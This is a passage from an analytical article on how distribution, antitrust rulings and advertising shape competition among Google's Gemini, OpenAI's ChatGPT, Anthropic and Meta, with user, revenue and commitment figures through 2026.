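Android is probably more important to the Gemini app than Chrome or the Apple agreement. Google has been replacing its older voice assistant on Android with Gemini, so someone who used to ask the phone to set a timer may now be asking Gemini. Other manufacturers make most Android phones, and Google pays some of them for placement. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company had begun paying Samsung that January to preinstall Gemini.

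In Chrome, Gemini can answer questions about the open page, so the user does not have to copy text into another service. In January 2025 Google added Gemini to its Workspace business plans and raised their price, so companies on those plans now pay for it whether or not their staff use it.

### Gemini's users and ChatGPT's

Google's figures for the app count monthly users, meaning people who used it at least once in a month.

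| Date | Monthly users of the Gemini app |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 350 million |
| July 2025 | 450 million |
| October 2025 | 650 million |
| February 2026 | 750 million |
| 22 July 2026 | 950 million |
| 11 August 2026 | More than 1 billion |

The first figure comes from an internal document shown in court, and the others come from Google's announcements. Kanchwala's *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'* (2026) gave the figure for October 2025, and EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026) gave the two figures for summer 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Google based the one billion figure on how many people use the app across its ecosystem. That count excludes Siri's users because Apple had not yet released the new Siri.

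Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* reported that installation on Android phones drove most of the adoption, that one user in ten was on an Apple device, and that 63% of users speak to the app. Many of those who speak to it may be giving the short commands they used to give the old assistant, which would make them less valuable to Google than people who ask it research or shopping questions.

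OpenAI reports weekly users of ChatGPT, a stricter measure than monthly users because anyone who uses a service in a given week also counts as a user that month. In February 2026 it reported more than 900 million weekly users, when Gemini had 750 million monthly users. ChatGPT's monthly total must have been higher still, so its lead in monthly users was larger than the difference between those two figures.

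The same court document gives a rare comparison of how often people returned. In March 2025 Gemini had 35 million daily users. Google estimated that ChatGPT had about 160 million daily and 600 million monthly users. Dividing daily by monthly users and multiplying by 30 gives the number of days a month on which the average user opened each service:

- Gemini: 35 ÷ 350 × 30 = 3 days
- ChatGPT: 160 ÷ 600 × 30 = 8 days

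Those figures are old, and Gemini has improved a lot since, but they show how much a monthly count can overstate the use of an app that comes with the phone.

Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic, put Gemini's share of visits to chatbot websites at about 22% in January 2026, up from 6% a year earlier. ChatGPT's share fell from 87% to about 65%. Preinstallation on phones cannot directly explain Gemini's gain, because people visit a website by choice. The gain came while Gemini 3 was at or near the top of the rankings and after one of Google's image tools had become very popular.

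The number of paying customers would be better evidence of attachment. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had more than 50 million consumer subscribers. Google's subscription totals are not comparable because they combine AI plans with storage and YouTube. Some subscribers may have Gemini's paid features even though they pay mainly to store photos and don't want those features.

### The agreement with Apple

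In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's own models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple said it had found Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for those models. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the two best models available when Apple made its choice.

The statement gave no price. Bloomberg reported in *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) that Apple had planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

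Apple presented the result, Siri AI, on 8 June. According to Apple (2026), it can answer questions from the web, search a user's messages and photos, see what is on the screen and carry out tasks in apps. Some of Apple's models run on the device and others on its servers. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second go* (2026) reported that harder requests use Nvidia chips.

Google has very little contact with the people who use Siri AI. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said, "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers" (Welch, 2026, *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*). He also said that Apple does not store requests and that no one else can see them. Apple's announcement of Siri AI did not mention Google, so users who like it have no particular reason to try the Gemini app.

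Siri AI came out in English on 14 September, and Apple added more languages on 26 October. The planned additions were French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, and Apple has not released it in China or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. The agreement therefore covers far fewer people so far than own iPhones. Some features also have usage limits, which most paid iCloud+ plans raise, 9to5Mac reported.

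#### What the agreement is worth to Google

The $1 billion is much less than Google pays Apple. Evidence in the US search case showed that Google paid about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser, and that this was 36% of the revenue from searches made there. Those searches therefore brought in about $56 billion, of which Google kept about $36 billion.

Siri AI can answer some questions that people used to type into Safari, and Google earns no search advertising revenue from those answers. On the 2022 figures, losing about 3% of Safari search revenue would cost Google as much as Apple reportedly pays it for the models.

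The agreement is better for Google than that comparison makes it look. Apple wanted a better Siri and could have bought a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google would then have lost the same searches and received nothing. Supplying Apple also keeps a direct competitor out of the iPhone's built-in assistant for several years. The contract was especially useful in the summer of 2026, because Apple might have chosen differently then if it had been starting afresh.

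Apple has its own reason not to have Siri answer questions that would otherwise become profitable Google searches. Whenever Siri answers a question that would have earned Google $1 through Safari, Apple loses 36 cents. Apple might lose money this way on a question about car insurance, but not on one about an eclipse.

### How strong defaults are

A default works partly by saving people effort. Changing a phone's search engine takes less than a minute, but many people do not know they can, never think about it, or assume the alternatives are worse. If most people would choose Google anyway, paying to be the default would change little.

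In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the US search case that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He found that about half of all American searches went through access points covered by Google's contracts, such as Safari's address bar. Google paid $26.3 billion for default placement in 2021. According to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google’s Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026), Google shared its advertising revenue with browser and phone makers only if they made it their exclusive default search engine.

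Evidence from the case suggests that defaults strongly affect which search engine people use. Bing, the default in Microsoft's Edge browser, handled about 80% of searches there, compared with roughly 6% of searches overall. Google also estimated in 2020 that it would lose 60% to 80% of its iPhone searches if another search engine replaced it as the default.

Neither figure measures the effect of the default alone. People who dislike Microsoft's products tend to install Chrome, so those who stay with Edge are more willing than most to use Bing. Google's estimate was an internal forecast of something that had never happened, although Google took the risk seriously enough to keep paying. In an actual case, Mozilla switched Firefox's default search engine in the US from Google to Yahoo in 2014. Many users changed it back, and Mozilla returned to Google three years later.

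#### A field experiment

Allcott, Castillo, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations experimentally in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They recruited a sample of desktop internet users, recorded their searches and randomly assigned them to different treatments:

- **A forced choice.** Some Google users had to pick a search engine from a list. This raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points.
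- **A paid trial.** Others received an offer of money to use Bing for two weeks. Those who accepted came to think better of it, and about a third preferred to keep it once the payments ended.
- **A changed default.** The researchers changed the default from Google to Bing for another group, and many of these users did not change it back.

Forcing people to choose a search engine had little effect. Most chose Google again, so the effort of switching keeps few people there. But many had misjudged Bing because they had not used it recently, and some did not care enough to reverse a change someone else had made. In the researchers' model, correcting people's beliefs and removing the obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points.

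The experiment covered desktop computers, while Google's most expensive contracts cover phones, where changing settings may be harder. The participants had also agreed to take part in research and may have paid more attention than most people. Even with those limits, the experiment helps explain the conflicting evidence from the trial. A default is valuable because it determines what people try, and many then keep using it.

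### Whether defaults matter as much for chatbots

ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot without being the default on any major phone or browser, while Google owned both Android and Chrome. Microsoft put its Copilot assistant into Windows and Edge and added a key for it to new keyboards, but Copilot has attracted far fewer consumers than ChatGPT.

People still took questions elsewhere even though Google was the default search engine in Safari. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified in May 2025 that Safari searches had fallen the previous month for the first time, and he attributed the fall to AI. Google responded that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

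People who type a question into a browser's address bar usually accept the browser's choice of search engine, whereas people who open ChatGPT have chosen it themselves. Habit now makes existing ChatGPT users harder for Google to attract. They may also have something to lose by leaving, because a chatbot that remembers past conversations becomes more useful over time.

But the people who adopted chatbots early were unusually interested in them. Those who start in 2026 may care less about which one they use and settle for whichever one their phone's power button opens. Someone who last tried Google's chatbot when it was called Bard may also have an outdated opinion of it. A preinstalled app gives that person a reason to try it again, as the paid trial did for participants in the experiment, but without payment.

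Comparing Gemini's use on Apple and Android devices gives a rough idea of how much preinstallation helps. About one in ten of Gemini's billion users, or 100 million people, use it on Apple devices, where it isn't a default. More than a billion iPhones and more than three billion Android devices are in use, so Gemini reaches at most 10% of iPhones and 30% of Android devices. Preinstallation may not account for all of the difference. People who choose Android may already like Google's services more, and some of the other 900 million users use Gemini on a computer.

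Defaults could become more important as assistants start to act for people. An assistant that can read the screen, send a message and book a table needs permissions that only the maker of the phone's operating system can grant, so a slightly worse model with access to everything on the phone may be more useful than a better one in a separate app.

### The remedies in the US search case

Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment that December. The government had asked for much more than it got.

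| Proposal or issue | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome | Refused |
| Possible later sale of Android | Refused |
| Ban on payments for default placement | Refused |
| Exclusive distribution contracts | Banned for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app |
| Making access to the Play app store depend on placement of those products | Banned |
| Making payments depend on placement for more than a year | Banned |
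| Search data | Google must share some of its index and data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors |
| Search results | Google must supply them to qualified competitors on a limited basis |

The remedies last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome because Google had not used the browser to impose its illegal restrictions. He allowed the payments to continue because ending them would hurt the companies that receive them, in some cases severely. Mozilla, for example, gets most of its revenue from Google.

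#### How the court treated AI products

The original case was about search engines, but Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". At the remedies hearing, an executive of Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, testified that Google's contract had prevented Motorola from making Perplexity the default assistant on its phones. The head of ChatGPT testified that Google had turned down OpenAI's request for access to search data.

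Mehta included the Gemini app in his order to stop Google from doing with chatbots what it had done with search. Google can still pay Samsung to install Gemini, but it cannot require Samsung to leave out ChatGPT. The agreement with Apple probably falls outside these limits, because Google supplies a model for Apple's own product and Apple does not distribute the Gemini app.

Mehta also chose restraint because he thought the companies building chatbots were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been for years. The *Amicus Brief* by Economic Liberties, which campaigns against monopolies, objects that he found the AI market competitive and then left Google free to use its payments and search index to dominate it.

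In *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*, Economic Liberties treats Gemini's growth as proof of the power of distribution. The growth fits that argument, but Google's models also improved greatly at the same time, and Gemini gained website visits as well as phone users. ChatGPT's early success is harder for the group to explain, because Google had the same channels in 2023 and Bard gained little from them.

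#### Would a ban on payments hurt Google?

A ban on paying Apple could leave Google better off. Under the 2022 terms, Google paid Apple $36 of every $100 it earned from Safari searches and kept $64. With a ban, it would keep all the revenue that remained, and would end up with less than before only if it lost more than 36% of its original Safari search revenue.

The result depends mainly on how Apple would respond. If Apple asked people to choose a search engine, the field experiment suggests that very few would leave, and Google would gain. If Apple made another search engine the default, Google's estimate suggests a loss well above 36%.

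Siri AI makes a ban on Google's payments to Apple more dangerous for Google than it would have been a few years ago. Without the payments, Apple would lose no revenue when Siri answered a question about insurance instead of sending it to Google. Apple would then have a strong reason to steer the most valuable queries to Siri, which might be using a model supplied by Google.

#### The appeals

Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026, and its 100-page opening brief asks the court to overturn the whole judgment. Bloomberg's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported that the Justice Department and a group of states, which want tougher remedies, appealed on 3 February.

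The dispute over remedies is mostly about payments. In its July brief, the government argues that Mehta made a legal error by rejecting a ban on them without deciding whether one was needed, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief* summarises a brief in which eight economists, lawyers and technologists supported stronger remedies. The states warned that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with money from its illegal conduct, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

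Google argues that it won its position by having a better product. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it said, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). But the court's finding concerned the exclusive contracts, and a company with the best search engine can still use illegal contracts to keep rivals away from users.

The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the lower court over how to carry out the existing order. Google says the government's proposals go further than Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

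### European rules on phones and assistants

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest technology platforms, requires Google to let Android users choose a search engine and browser, give other companies access to features of the phone, and share search data with competing search engines. Google has offered some form of search choice on European Android phones for years and still handles about 90% of European searches. In Russia, the local search engine Yandex gained substantially after a similar choice screen appeared in 2017. Choice screens seem to help most when people already know and like an alternative.

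In January 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law, opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do about AI. One concerns giving rival assistants the same access to Android features that Gemini has, and the other concerns search data, including whether chatbot companies can receive it. Equal access to Android would weaken Google's advantage in assistants that act for users, and would do so more directly than anything in the American judgment.

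The same law is keeping Siri AI off European iPhones. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it would have to give every rival assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps. It said regulators had rejected all its proposals, including an intermediary called Trusted System Agent that it would introduce over 18 months. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, replied that Apple was "simply unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met European privacy and security standards.

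The security concern is real, because attackers can trick AI assistants into revealing data or taking harmful actions. Apple also has a commercial reason to warn of this danger, since it benefits from keeping the deepest access for its own assistant. The dispute delays the spread of Google's technology through Siri in Europe, but it also means users there take more of their questions to Safari, where Google can sell ads.

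### Gemini's growth while its models trailed

Use of Gemini grew throughout the months of 2026 when Google had no competitive large model. The announced totals allow a rough comparison with earlier periods.

| Period | Position of Google's models | Users added | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2025 | Before Gemini 3 | 200 million | 14 million |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | At or near the top after mid-November | 100 million | 7 million |
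| February to July 2026 | First in February, then falling behind | 200 million | 8 million |
| 22 July to 11 August 2026 | Well behind | About 50 million | About 17 million |

The last figure is unreliable because Google rounds its totals, and a small rounding error makes a large difference over a period as short as three weeks. Even without that figure, growth was no slower in the first half of 2026 than during the winter, when Gemini 3 was among the best models. The fastest reliably measured growth came before Gemini 3, when the new image tool was attracting people who probably didn't follow benchmarks.

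Google still gave the figure as one billion when it reported results on 28 October, according to Xinhua. If growth had continued at the spring's rate for another 11 weeks, the total would have reached nearly 1.1 billion. Growth may have slowed just as Google's models recovered, or Google may have been waiting for a more impressive number to announce.

These figures support the claim that distribution can make up for a weaker model, but they are not a strong test of it. Google trailed mainly in coding and long office tasks, which few people attempt in a free phone app. It kept updating the fast Flash models that most users of the free app relied on, so someone asking for a recipe in July had little reason to notice that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late.

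Monthly user totals can also rise while use falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that Gemini gains 100 million people who open it twice a month, while 20 million people who used it every day move to ChatGPT but still open Gemini occasionally. Gemini's monthly users rise by 100 million, but its monthly visits fall by about 400 million. A weaker model would probably lose the most demanding users first, who are also the most likely to pay.

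Albergotti wrote in August that Gemini was the only chatbot to rival OpenAI's among consumers and was gaining ground, even though he put Google about six months behind on coding. He thought Google was probably best placed to win the consumer market, partly because it controls Android. That is reasonable for ordinary questions, which several companies' models now answer well enough. Distribution gives Google time to fix a weak model, but it didn't make Bard popular when ChatGPT was plainly better.

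## Advertising in ChatGPT and the business models of the newer labs

ChatGPT won its users without a phone operating system or a dominant browser, but roughly nine in ten pay nothing. In February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads on its free and cheapest plans, so it now competes with Google for advertisers as well as users. Anthropic shows no ads and has higher revenue than OpenAI, mostly from businesses and developers. Both companies lack Google's advertising profits to pay for data centres, though they also have no search revenue to protect.

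### How ChatGPT chooses and sells ads

OpenAI announced its rules for ads on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* and began testing ads in the United States on 9 February. The ads appear to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month, but not on more expensive plans or business accounts. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). At launch, OpenAI ruled out ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and ads for anyone it believed to be under 18.

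A labeled ad appears below the answer. In one of OpenAI's illustrations, a person asks for Mexican dinner party recipes, and an ad for hot sauce follows the recipes.

In October OpenAI explained how its software picks an ad (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). The software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses these to look up possible ads. A language model trained for the job also suggests ads based on the conversation. The system then runs an auction (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). All this happens outside the system that writes the answer, so a slow ad server doesn't delay the reply.

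Advertisers can pay per click, as on Google. They can also name a goal, such as sales or sign-ups, and let OpenAI's software adjust each bid to reach it. By the end of August these two methods accounted for most campaigns, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would put users' trust ahead of revenue. It also said it does not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT. But its position on advertising has changed before. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, recalled that Altman had once called ads in a chatbot "unsettling" and a "last resort".

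### What the ads earn

OpenAI reports its ad revenue as an annualized run rate, which extends revenue from a short recent period to a full year. The rate reached $1 billion at the end of August. In early December OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said it had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Advertisers spend unusually large amounts around Cyber Monday, so the $2 billion rate better reflects an ordinary month. Google Search takes in about $250 billion a year, more than 100 times the $2 billion rate.

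The number of advertisers has grown faster than revenue. It rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Average annual revenue per advertiser therefore fell from $50,000, based on the August run rate and count, to at most $20,000, based on the pre-holiday run rate and the October count. Small businesses, which spend less than large brands, have been able to buy ads for themselves since May, so the average could fall without early advertisers cutting back.

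### Chatbot ads compared with search ads

Over several messages, a ChatGPT user may reveal that she is 23, has just bought a used car and can spend $100 a month, which is much more than a search for "car insurance quote" would reveal. An insurer that wants young drivers would pay extra to reach her. But it cannot see the conversation and receives only totals for views and clicks, so it has to trust OpenAI's software to recognise her. Advertisers who use Google's AI Max need similar trust, though they have many years of results from Google to judge it by.

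Many ChatGPT conversations also have nothing to do with buying. A car insurer has little reason to advertise to someone who asks ChatGPT to rewrite a cover letter or asks Google about a treaty.

A search results page can show several ads above the first link, while OpenAI's early examples show a single ad below the answer. In the car insurance auction from the first section, a thousand queries earned Google $178 from insurer B in first place and $125 from insurer A in second. Having only one position would eliminate the $125 and reduce revenue from these queries by 41% if bids and B's clicks stayed the same. Bids would probably rise because the loser would get no ad, but an ad that people reach only after reading a full answer may attract fewer clicks. A long conversation partly makes up for this by giving OpenAI several chances to show an ad.

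OpenAI offers advertisers tools to measure results, as Google has long done. An advertiser can report purchases by people who clicked its ads, either through a piece of code on its website called a pixel or from its own servers. Results so far are mixed. In late August several advertising agencies wrote on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads were not performing for them, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Days later OpenAI published an example of an online shop whose ads brought in three times what they cost over 28 days.

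An advertiser that gets $3 of sales for each $1 of advertising can still lose money. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it has only 90 cents to cover that $1. Some of those customers would also have bought without the ad. On the other hand, a person may see a product in ChatGPT and later reach the shop through Google, which would then get the credit for the sale. OpenAI chose its own example and the agencies did not publish a systematic comparison, so nobody outside the company can yet say whether ChatGPT ads work as well as search ads.

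### Trust in answers that carry ads

OpenAI said in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed the ads. It published no figures, and it had been running ads for less than seven weeks.

An experiment with a different kind of chatbot ad gives a reason to be careful with such measures. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers, comparing the reactions of 179 people who used versions with and without ads. Participants tended to trust the versions with ads more than the ordinary version. Most became critical only after the questionnaire drew their attention to the products. When asked about drawbacks, 53 named worse answers, 39 biased answers and 26 manipulation, while 22 said the ads had reduced their trust in the chatbot.

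The experiment shows that a company could blend ads into answers without seeing a problem in its trust scores until users found out. It does not show that ChatGPT's ads damage trust, because they are much easier to recognise than the ones tested. OpenAI wrote in August that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" usually describes ads that resemble the material around them, but OpenAI repeated in the same announcement that it would keep ads separate from answers.

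### Revenue and losses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. At the end of November, the company's total run rate was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Even the Cyber Monday figure for ads was only 6% of that. The rest comes from consumer subscriptions and businesses, which each contribute about half of revenue. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026).

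Anthropic sells Claude mainly to companies, including software developers who pay by the token to build on it. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the filing that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. Staff at large companies who use Claude for work other than coding bring in less than $75 a month each on average. Ads earn far less than that from a ChatGPT user. At the pre-holiday rate of $2 billion a year, they bring in $2 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, though some of those users never see an ad.

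The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's third quarters. OpenAI's results come from documents it gave investors, as reported in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic's come from its filing, as reported in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
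| Revenue | $10.0bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth from second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $13.5bn | $0.6bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

(The adjusted margins leave out employees' pay in shares. OpenAI's operating loss is the adjusted loss of $10.9 billion plus $2.6 billion of such pay.)

The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than it looks. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $25, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $25 cost, while OpenAI might record $75 of revenue and no cost. The profit is the same either way, so the accounting doesn't explain why OpenAI loses so much more.

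Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed the loss mainly on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. It spent $5 billion on this short-term capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The quarter also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, though its adjusted margin had fallen from 19% to 15%.

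### Is it an advantage to have no older business?

Anthropic concentrated on coding and soon saw results, with quarterly revenue 12 times as high as a year earlier. Unlike Google, it did not have to divide its chips and engineers between coding agents and a search engine.

Having no older business does not guarantee such attention. OpenAI also started without one, but ChatGPT's success gave it a huge consumer product to run, and Anthropic overtook it in sales to companies. By 2026 ChatGPT was itself an established business that OpenAI had to defend against Gemini and other rivals.

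The newer labs are more exposed than Google when a model disappoints. OpenAI's run rate was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and 20% below its internal target. The Wall Street Journal's sources, whom Forlini cited, attributed this at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. The model came out in mid-November, so it can explain little of the stagnation before then. Investors have reacted to the slowdown, and OpenAI is having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round even after lowering both its target valuation and the amount it wants to raise. Alphabet's revenue, by contrast, kept growing while Google went more than seven months without a new large model.

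OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. Fortune's source put the company's reserves at $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

Anthropic is in a stronger position. Mowshowitz pointed out that it had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion, so it had used very little of its investors' money. Its listing in November raised another $81 billion, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

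#### Spending commitments

Those reserves are small compared with Anthropic's $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

| | Commitments | Annual revenue at third-quarter rate | Years of revenue |
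|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $895bn | $68bn | 13 |
| Alphabet | $1,055bn | $510bn | 2 |

(Alphabet's total combines its purchase commitments with leases that have not started.)

Anthropic's payments are spread over many years, and its revenue has been growing much faster than Alphabet's, so the ratio overstates the risk. But if demand for its models stalled, Anthropic would have no search revenue to cover its costs.

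OpenAI is privately held and does not have to publish an equivalent figure. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That figure is more than a year old and included plans less firm than a signed lease.

Both companies also depend on buildings and chips owned by other companies. Anthropic rents from Google, whose models compete with Claude, and from SpaceX, which merged with the rival lab xAI in February 2026. According to the investment site inter.capital, the SpaceX contract costs $1.25 billion a month and runs until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. The exit clause protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceX take back the capacity when chips are scarce. Anthropic is building its own infrastructure partly to replace expensive short-term rentals, which is one reason its commitments are so large.

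Price competition makes the dependence harder to sustain. OpenAI's third-quarter recovery came partly from "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic estimated that its own price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Google can pay for low prices with advertising profits, while the newer labs have to cover them from other model sales or investors' money.

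Having no older business therefore helped Anthropic choose its product, but it also makes the consequences of a wrong choice much worse. Google could withstand being late with coding agents, but Anthropic probably could not have survived as an independent frontier laboratory if it had made the same mistake.

### Does OpenAI now face Google's conflict?

Google's AI answers can reduce ad revenue from its own search results pages. OpenAI never had such pages to sell ads on, so any revenue from an ad below a ChatGPT answer is a gain unless the ad drives the user away.

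OpenAI also has a stronger reason than Google to give the best possible answer, because an answer that persuades a free user to subscribe earns it far more than a click on an ad. A free user who moves to Go pays $96 a year, as much as ads bring in from 48 average users at the pre-holiday rate.

OpenAI faces the same conflict on a smaller scale. It now earns money when a person clicks on an ad, and someone who has already chosen an insurer from the answer has less reason to click. Because the ad software is separate from the answer software, an advertiser can't buy a sentence in the answer, but OpenAI's managers could still decide to give shorter answers to product questions or place ads higher up. Google has also long kept ads separate from its ranking of links, and it still has to decide how much of the page each gets.

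OpenAI's losses make advertising more tempting. Covering its adjusted operating loss at the third-quarter rate would take about $44 billion a year in additional revenue, even if that revenue cost nothing to earn. Advertising is one of the few businesses that could grow that large, and OpenAI already has the audience. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) drew on his history of Google's rise and concluded that OpenAI's story is different but that the company hopes for a similar outcome.

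Google's own history is a reason to doubt that early principles will hold. In a 1998 research paper, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, warned that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers and against users. Google started selling ads two years later, first as a few short texts set apart from the results. Over time it gave ads much more of the page while still keeping them separate from the links.

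The conflict could become sharper if ChatGPT starts making purchases for people. An agent that compared insurers and bought the policy itself would leave no opportunity to show the user an ad. OpenAI gets only about 4% of its revenue from ads in an ordinary month, so it can afford to build that agent even if doing so destroys its ad business. If ads grew to half of its revenue, it would have the same reason to hesitate as the incumbent. Anthropic could offer such an agent without losing any ad revenue, although it would face a similar conflict if it charged sellers a commission.

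## Meta: another advertising company that changed its AI leadership

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, depends on advertising even more than Google does. Its ads brought in $63.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). That was 98% of Meta's revenue and almost the same amount as Google Search earned. Meta also put a new leader in charge of AI after a disappointing model, a year before Google did. Better models threaten Meta's ads much less than they threaten search ads, so comparing the two companies is a rough test of how far Google's difficulties come from having Search to protect.

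### From Llama 4 to Meta Superintelligence Labs

Until 2025 Meta let anyone download its main language models, called Llama. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that Meta could afford this because it did not make its money by selling access to models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed developers. Meta had advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a site where people choose between anonymous chatbots' answers, but it had entered a specially tuned version that it did not release. The version people could download ranked much lower.

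Zuckerberg then rebuilt Meta's AI operation. In June 2025 Meta invested about $15 billion in Scale AI, which labels data for training models (Capital Brief, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg’s superintelligence team*). Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer and head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) puts the whole bet at more than $100 billion. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

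Meta also tried to hire researchers from its rivals. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that it had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down a package worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description, and he joined the company a few months later. Most recruits must have received far less, but in October 2025 Li said pay for AI specialists would be the second-largest source of cost growth in 2026, after computing, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*.

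Yann LeCun, who started Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a company. He had long argued that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and wanted to work on world models. The reorganisation had also placed him under Wang, who had never run a research laboratory. Some long-serving DeepMind staff also disliked their company's turn from research to products.

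Wang was still at Meta in late November 2026, when *Alexandr Wang warns superintelligence is arriving at Meta* (Cole, 2026) reported his views on how the coming year could shape control of the technology. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) reported that Dawn Song became vice-president of AI research in June, and *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that Metz, an OpenAI researcher, joined in August. A Wall Street Journal profile, which Globes republished as *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא* (2026), credited Wang with putting Meta back in the race but said he had caused resentment among employees.

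### The Muse models

The new division's models are called Muse.

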